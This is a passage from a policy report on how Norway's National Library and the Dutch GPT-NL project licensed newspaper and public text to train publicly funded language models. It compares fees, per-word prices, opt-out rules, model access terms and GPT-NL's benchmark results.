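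Nobody knows what rate a levy should charge. Known licensing deals imply per-word prices that differ by a factor of hundreds, and a regulator would have to choose one and then divide the money among millions of owners. A levy on every AI company's revenue would also charge a company that trained only on permitted text at the same rate as one that trained on pirated books, which would remove a reason to avoid unlicensed text. Exempting companies that used only permitted text would fix that, but somebody would have to check their data, which would bring back the cost of provenance checks. For open-weight models, the levy would also have to apply to companies that sell services built on them, many of which had no part in choosing the training text.

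#### Publicly funded open collections

If a government pays to scan, clean and check text once, every developer can use it without repeating the work, because using text does not use it up. Of the four remedies, only this one reliably gives fully open developers what they need. It also avoids the legal uncertainty that start-up investors fear.

Modern writing is expensive to include in a public collection. Old books and government documents need only scanning and cleaning, but a government that wants to publish recent novels or newspapers has to compensate the owner for every later sale, for the same reason that a fully open developer would. Public collections therefore tend to be strong in old and official text and weak in recent prose. They also help the largest companies as much as anyone else, because a frontier developer can add them to the data it already has. A public collection can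 help a small developer build better models without necessarily narrowing the gap with frontier developers.

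## How Norway and the Netherlands obtained text for public models

Norway and the Netherlands have each negotiated with news publishers for text to train publicly funded language models. Norway's National Library pays a fixed sum every year and may give its models away. The Dutch project, GPT-NL, paid nothing in advance and promised publishers half of the finished model's licence fees, so it has to control who gets the model.

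### Norway's agreement with Kopinor

Kopinor is a Norwegian collecting society for authors, publishers and other rights holders. On 19 December 2025 it signed a contract with the National Library on behalf of 23 organisations, from newspaper owners and the journalists' union to comedy writers. The parties justify the deal in its preamble by citing the library's Mímir experiments, in which training on newspapers raised a Norwegian model's total score by more than 6%.

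Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, the library pays NOK 45 million for 2026, or about $4.5 million at ten kroner to the dollar. The fee then rises with consumer prices. Neither party can end the contract before 1 January 2028 unless one of them breaks it or circumstances change materially, so the library has committed to paying at least NOK 90 million. Models the library has trained and released before the contract ends can stay in circulation.

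The fee is large compared with the cost of computing. Training one Mímir model took 50,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $200,000 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. A year's fee would pay for more than 20 such runs.

The licence covers newspaper text, but not pictures, audio, video, magazines, weeklies or the specialist press. The library may use the text for pretraining and for the later training needed to make a general model reliable and less biased.

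The English contract and Kopinor's website contradict each other on the age limit. The contract covers publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which, read literally, means only news less than a year old. Kopinor's website describes the agreement as covering newspaper content more than one year old, which is almost certainly right. Publishers most need to protect recent articles, and a licence for those alone would exclude nearly all the newspapers in the library's collections. The library also required the text remaining after opt-outs to be representative of different periods, and a single year of news could not be. The English wording is probably a poor translation of something like "up to one year ago", though only the Norwegian text could settle it.

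#### Opt-outs and publishers outside Kopinor

Rights holders can withdraw their works at any time, but only from future training. Publishers can also list individual articles for removal, for instance because of defamation or privacy, and the library must delete the listed articles from its training text every three months. If so many publishers leave that the remaining text is no longer representative, the library can renegotiate the fee or end the contract.

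Kopinor does not represent everyone who has written for a Norwegian newspaper. Extended collective licensing can fill this gap, but only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative of the field. If the law on extended licences turns out not to cover AI training, the library and Kopinor split the cost of any claims equally. Kopinor bears the cost of other claims over uses the library has paid for. This gives a public body a good deal of legal certainty that it could not get from dozens of separate contracts.

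#### Free models, private text

The library may release its trained models free of charge, and companies can build on them. The contract rules out specialised models that could deliver media or news services. A start-up could turn a Norwegian model into a customer service assistant but not into a news app. Publishers that stay in the agreement are exempt from one clause of the model licence, presumably the one containing this restriction. The library has to watch for breaches, warn offenders and end their licence if they persist. Ending a licence will be difficult to enforce against someone who already has the weights.

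The training text stays with the library. A company that wants it must get permission from the publishers, and the library will then help deliver it. Norwegian universities may train research models on the text and share them on the library's terms, but only where the library has legal authority to pass the text on. The models can therefore be open-weight, apart from the restriction on news, but not fully open.

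The contract also leaves the library free to build on another developer's model, regardless of its training text. This conflicts somewhat with the preamble, in which the parties complain that global technology companies built generative AI largely by using copyrighted works unlawfully. A Norwegian model could be trained on paid-for Norwegian newspapers and still get most of its ability from unlicensed text from elsewhere.

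The clause also affects what the fee buys. In Mímir, publishers' text made almost no difference when training started from Mistral's model. If the library takes the same approach, as Mímir's results suggest it should, NOK 45 million a year may buy a very small improvement on those tests. The Swedish BonLM experiment is more encouraging, because its news archive added a lot of factual knowledge even when training started from an existing model.

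The agreement does not cover books. Kopinor has a separate deal that lets the library put books published up to 2005 online for readers in Norway, but it does not cover training. As of August 2026, Kopinor's list of agreements with the library included none for training on books. In Mímir, newspapers improved the model more than books did, which is some reason to begin with newspapers.

### What Norway pays per word

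The contract does not state how much text it covers. Mímir's newspaper collection is the best available guide, at 9.0 billion words after cleaning:

*NOK 45 million ÷ 9.0 billion words = NOK 0.005 per word, or NOK 5 per thousand words per year*

That is about 50 US cents. The next table compares it with figures for the commercial deals and the Anthropic settlement, all of which depend on assumptions about length or output.

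| Deal | Price per thousand words | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $62.50 | Per title |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | $39 | Once, for past copying |
| New York Times and Amazon, with the archive | $5.60–$6.90 | Every year |
| Reddit and Google | $1.50 | Every year |
| Kopinor and the National Library | $0.50 | Every year |

The Norwegian price is by far the lowest, but the library must pay for at least two years, so the real minimum is about a dollar. The figure could also be far off, because the library may hold much more newspaper text than Mímir used, which would lower the price per word, and publishers may withdraw some of it, which would raise the price.

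Several things probably keep the price down. The text is old news in a language with few buyers, and the National Library already had access to it because Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit their publications there. The library will not show articles to readers, and the ban on news services protects publishers from a direct competitor. The licence is also non-exclusive, so publishers can sell the same archive again. However, the library may give the resulting models to everyone, and a commercial seller would normally charge more for that.

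At the Norwegian rate, a trillion tokens would cost about $375 million a year. That is far less than the $1.1 billion implied by Reddit's price, but still more than a public project can afford. Under the agreement, a developer can buy a few billion words of good text in one language, but then has to combine them with other text.

### GPT-NL: permission for everything

GPT-NL is a Dutch and English model that three public bodies have been building since late 2023. They are TNO, the national organisation for applied research; SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions; and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The government gave the project €13.5 million, and TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) puts the team at about 25 people.

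Norway's contract allows building on an existing model, but the GPT‑NL team chose to train from scratch. TNO's *GPT‑NL* explains that this prevents the model from inheriting text of unclear origin. The team also required positive permission for every source, through a contract, a permissive licence or the public domain, which is much stricter than the EU's opt-out rule.

Van Oort and colleagues write that the team avoided most of Common Crawl because the law lets owners object in any machine-readable form, and Common Crawl checks only some of these, such as robots.txt. No available crawler can recognise all of them with an acceptable error rate. A developer who relies on robots.txt alone might therefore train on text whose owner has validly opted out.

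The team also left out Wikipedia. If a court treated a model as an adaptation of its training text, Wikipedia's CC BY-SA terms would extend to the model, which the project wanted to license commercially. Paul Keller calls this assumption "almost certainly not true" in *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), published by Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge. To replace Wikipedia, the team turned entries from the Wikidata database into Dutch sentences, which yielded 1.3 billion tokens.

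#### The training text

The team's own count of distinct text comes to about 550 billion tokens.

| Part | Tokens | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, public | 36 billion | Municipal council papers, other government documents, court rulings, translated video transcripts |
| Dutch, licensed | About 25 billion | News archives and text from other partners |
| English | 207 billion | Old books and newspapers, research papers |
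| Code | 232 billion | Permissively licensed software |
| German and Danish | 48 billion | Old books, EU documents |

Dutch makes up about a tenth of the total. Council papers supply 14 billion of the 36 billion public Dutch tokens, and three quarters of the English text is old and out of copyright. The everyday modern prose that Comma lacked is even scarcer here. Van Oort and colleagues searched seven Common Crawl snapshots and found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens on pages with a Creative Commons licence. After they narrowed the set of accepted licences and checked the largest sites by hand, 37 million words remained.

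The GPT-NL team refused an encyclopedia whose licence is certain, but it took 48 billion English tokens of research papers from OpenAlex and produced 6.2 billion Dutch tokens by machine-translating transcripts from YouTube Commons. Kandpal and colleagues had rejected both sources because their licence labels are unreliable.

The GPT-NL team has published the public part of its training text under a CC BY licence but releases only metadata for the licensed part, so GPT-NL cannot be a fully open model either.

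#### The deal with publishers

In July 2025, members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of Dutch commercial news publishers, agreed to supply the archives of more than 30 national and regional titles. The news agency ANP joined them. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) reports that this gave GPT-NL over 20 billion tokens and would double its high-quality Dutch text. GPT-NL (2026), the team's March 2026 presentation, describes the archives as 25 years of news. TNO called it the first time anywhere that private news publishers had collectively worked with an AI developer. Kopinor makes a similar claim for the Norwegian agreement, which came five months later but was the first of the two to guarantee payment.

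The Dutch publishers received no money up front. The team's slides from September 2025, Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL* (2025), explain that licensing the text in advance would have cost millions of euros that the team did not have. Instead, the owners of the data share half the revenue from commercial licences, and the other half pays for further development. Data providers can take their compensation as money or as access to the model, and they can join a Content Board that gives them a say in the project's future.

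Publishers worried about what would happen to their articles inside the model, so the team added technical measures to stop users from extracting them. The team had first planned to let providers withdraw at any time, but it could not retrain the model for every request. Now, when a provider withdraws, either the team blocks its content from reappearing in the model's output, or the provider keeps receiving money until a new version of the model replaces the old one.

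GPT-NL's revenue share depends on paying customers, so the project cannot simply post the weights online. Users must obtain them under a controlled licence, which also lets the team tell them when a data provider has withdrawn. GPT-NL is therefore not an open-weight model, although public money funded it. Norway can give its model away because it pays for the text with public money.

#### Training and pilots

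*System Architecture Document* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 26 billion parameters that processed 1.9 trillion tokens between June and December 2025, in three passes and a short final phase. It ran on 88 Nvidia H100 processors at the Dutch national supercomputer. At $4 an hour per processor, this would cost between $1 million and $1.5 million, at most about a tenth of the budget. The rest had to cover engineering and two years of finding, clearing and cleaning text.

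For the instruction stage after pretraining, the team had only about 10,000 specially written examples in March 2026, because suitable ones were difficult to write.

The first five GPT-NL pilots began in February 2026. None came from the open market, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). The interior ministry financed three: a chatbot used by nearly 30 municipalities, a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters, and an assistant that answers questions from government websites. The other two are at the forensic institute, which is adapting the model to sort evidence, and at TNO itself. The customers pay for the research, and the team compares GPT-NL with the models the customers already use.

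The national library, the KB, began studying possible uses in June, according to CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026). TNO had planned a wider release for the second half of the year. In November its project page still referred readers to the February progress report for the model's status and announced a test in the newsrooms of the publisher DPG Media. This suggests the project was still mainly running trials, but it does not rule out a limited release.

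### How well GPT-NL performs

The team aimed to match Llama 2 7B or GPT-3, which were already old when training began. Saskia Lensink, the product manager, has said that the model summarises better than GPT-3-era models, and according to the March presentation it also summarises better than OLMo 2. In a talk reported in IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026), Lensink said it worked well with documents supplied by the user but still needed to improve at simplifying text.

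The only detailed public comparison is much less favourable. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the forensic institute's part of the project until September 2025, analysed benchmark results that TNO had put in a technical document late that year. According to Open Future, he compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2 on four Dutch tests. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on every test. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely above guessing.

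Keller added the Swiss model Apertus, which was trained on web text minus opted-out sites. Its 8-billion-parameter version, less than a third of GPT-NL's size, did better on all four tests. On a Dutch version of MMLU, where random guessing scores zero, it reached 41, about the same as GPT-3.5. On summarising, GPT-NL scored about what a small model that cannot summarise Dutch would get. These results need not contradict the March claim, because OLMo 2 was trained mainly on English and may do equally badly in Dutch.

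These results come from the model before instruction training, which may have improved it, though Rijgersberg expects only modest gains. Keller writes that by June 2026 nobody with access had described the model's performance on the record, so the evidence is thin for a project with this much public attention.

Keller concludes that GPT-NL's refusal to use lawful web text is holding it back, but acknowledges that the comparison is not a controlled experiment. One large difference is that Apertus processed 15 trillion tokens in training, about eight times as many as GPT-NL. A model of GPT-NL's size would have needed roughly four years on the same 88 processors to process that many, so money explains part of the gap.

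Comma-2T trained on about 460 billion distinct tokens of permitted text in a two-trillion-token run, both close to GPT-NL's figures. It scored 49.8% on the English MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, with a quarter of GPT-NL's parameters. Using only permitted text therefore does not by itself leave a model with almost no factual knowledge. Comma's mixture was rich in research papers, StackExchange and Wikipedia, while GPT-NL's was mostly code, old print and government records, with no Wikipedia. GPT-NL was also tested in Dutch, which made up a tenth of its text. Its choice of sources probably hurt it more than the restriction to permitted text, though nobody has tested this by adding Wikipedia and training again.

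Apertus was also comfortably ahead on reading comprehension, which one of the four tests measured. That skill is central to the use Van Oort and colleagues have in mind. They argue that a language model is most useful for interpreting documents it is given, not as a store of knowledge, so they would call factual recall the wrong test. Their design is reasonable for a ministry with its own files.

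### Who gets paid

Keller's main objection to the Dutch deal is that the publishers' half of GPT-NL's revenue will be worth almost nothing if the model cannot compete. The deal also pays only those with enough bargaining power to negotiate, which in practice means organised publishers. The Auteursbond, the Dutch writers' union, has pointed out that it is unclear whether and how the journalists who wrote the articles will be compensated. Bloggers, forum users and freelance writers cannot join such an arrangement.

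The deal also does not affect the largest AI companies, which earn most of the industry's revenue and would never sign such a contract voluntarily. Keller prefers a compulsory levy on commercial AI services. He observes that GPT-NL has built something similar, with a common fund and a formula for dividing it, but on too small a base. Open Future has campaigned for such a levy, and its case is stronger if GPT-NL is weak.

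In Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), the project's team says that it never meant to rival frontier models, and that it kept to its principles although more data often improves performance. Rien van Beemen, who chairs NDP Nieuwsmedia, considers the deal a precedent that will strengthen journalism in the long run. TNO also argues that one owner's text is seldom worth much alone but becomes valuable when combined with everyone else's, which is a reason to share the proceeds of the whole. None of these arguments answers the point about the big companies. But a project can sign a contract now, without waiting for a parliament to pass a levy.

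Language is only part of the case for a national model. In a presentation described by The Low Countries, Lensink and Tanguy Coenen of the Belgian research institute imec showed that most commercial models already handle Dutch quite well. The Dutch government's argument is about control, and it gained force in June 2026, when the sudden loss of access to Anthropic's Fable model set off a Dutch debate about dependence on American suppliers.

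Norway's agreement is less open to some of these objections. The fee is guaranteed, however good the models are. Kopinor signed for organisations that include the journalists' union and several writers' associations, and the library must give it information about the text so that it can distribute the fee. A freelance reporter may still not receive a meaningful sum. The agreement is no better at making large AI companies pay. They contribute nothing to the fee and may use the resulting models for free, like anybody else, as long as they do not use them for news.

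### What other countries and small developers could copy

| | Norway | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to publishers | NOK 45 million a year | Half of licence revenue |
| Publishers who did not sign | Covered if the extended licence is approved | Left out |
| Starting point | Any model | Random parameters |
| Access to the model | Free, except for news services | By licence |
| Access to the training text | None | Public part only |

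Norway's approach depends on institutions that took decades to build. Its library already holds the newspapers, a society represents most kinds of writer, and the law can extend that society's agreements to non-members. EU countries are allowed to pass such a law, but they would still need a society with enough members. The United States has no general law of this kind, and American publishers and authors are far more numerous and less organised.

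The Netherlands obtained text without an extended licence. A trade association that included most commercial publishers took the role of a collecting society, and the publishers supplied text from their own archives. A country with a small, well-organised press could do the same fairly quickly. The approach would work much less well for books, because Meta found that the rights were spread among individual authors.

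GPT-NL's public corpus is the part other countries could copy most easily. Almost every country has council minutes, court rulings and parliamentary papers, and collecting them requires cooperation from public bodies but no licence fees. TNO did much of this work with the Open State Foundation, a Dutch group that promotes open government data. Any developer can now train on the corpus, including GPT-NL's competitors. GPT-NL's scores suggest that a country building a similar corpus should add Wikipedia and much more modern prose.

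Small private developers gain more from the models these projects produce than from their methods. Because public money paid the licensing fee, a Norwegian start-up can build on the library's free models without a negotiation it could not afford. To get the text itself, it would need its own agreement with the publishers, who do not have to offer it the library's price.

A revenue share like GPT-NL's would suit a start-up because it costs nothing until customers pay, but a private company with investors to repay would probably have to offer publishers money up front. Dutch publishers accepted a revenue share from a non-profit under public control, which puts its own share back into the model and gave them seats on a board. TNO stresses how different this felt from selling data to a large technology company. A developer that gives its model away has no licence revenue to share, so it could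 copy the Dutch terms only by giving up open weights.
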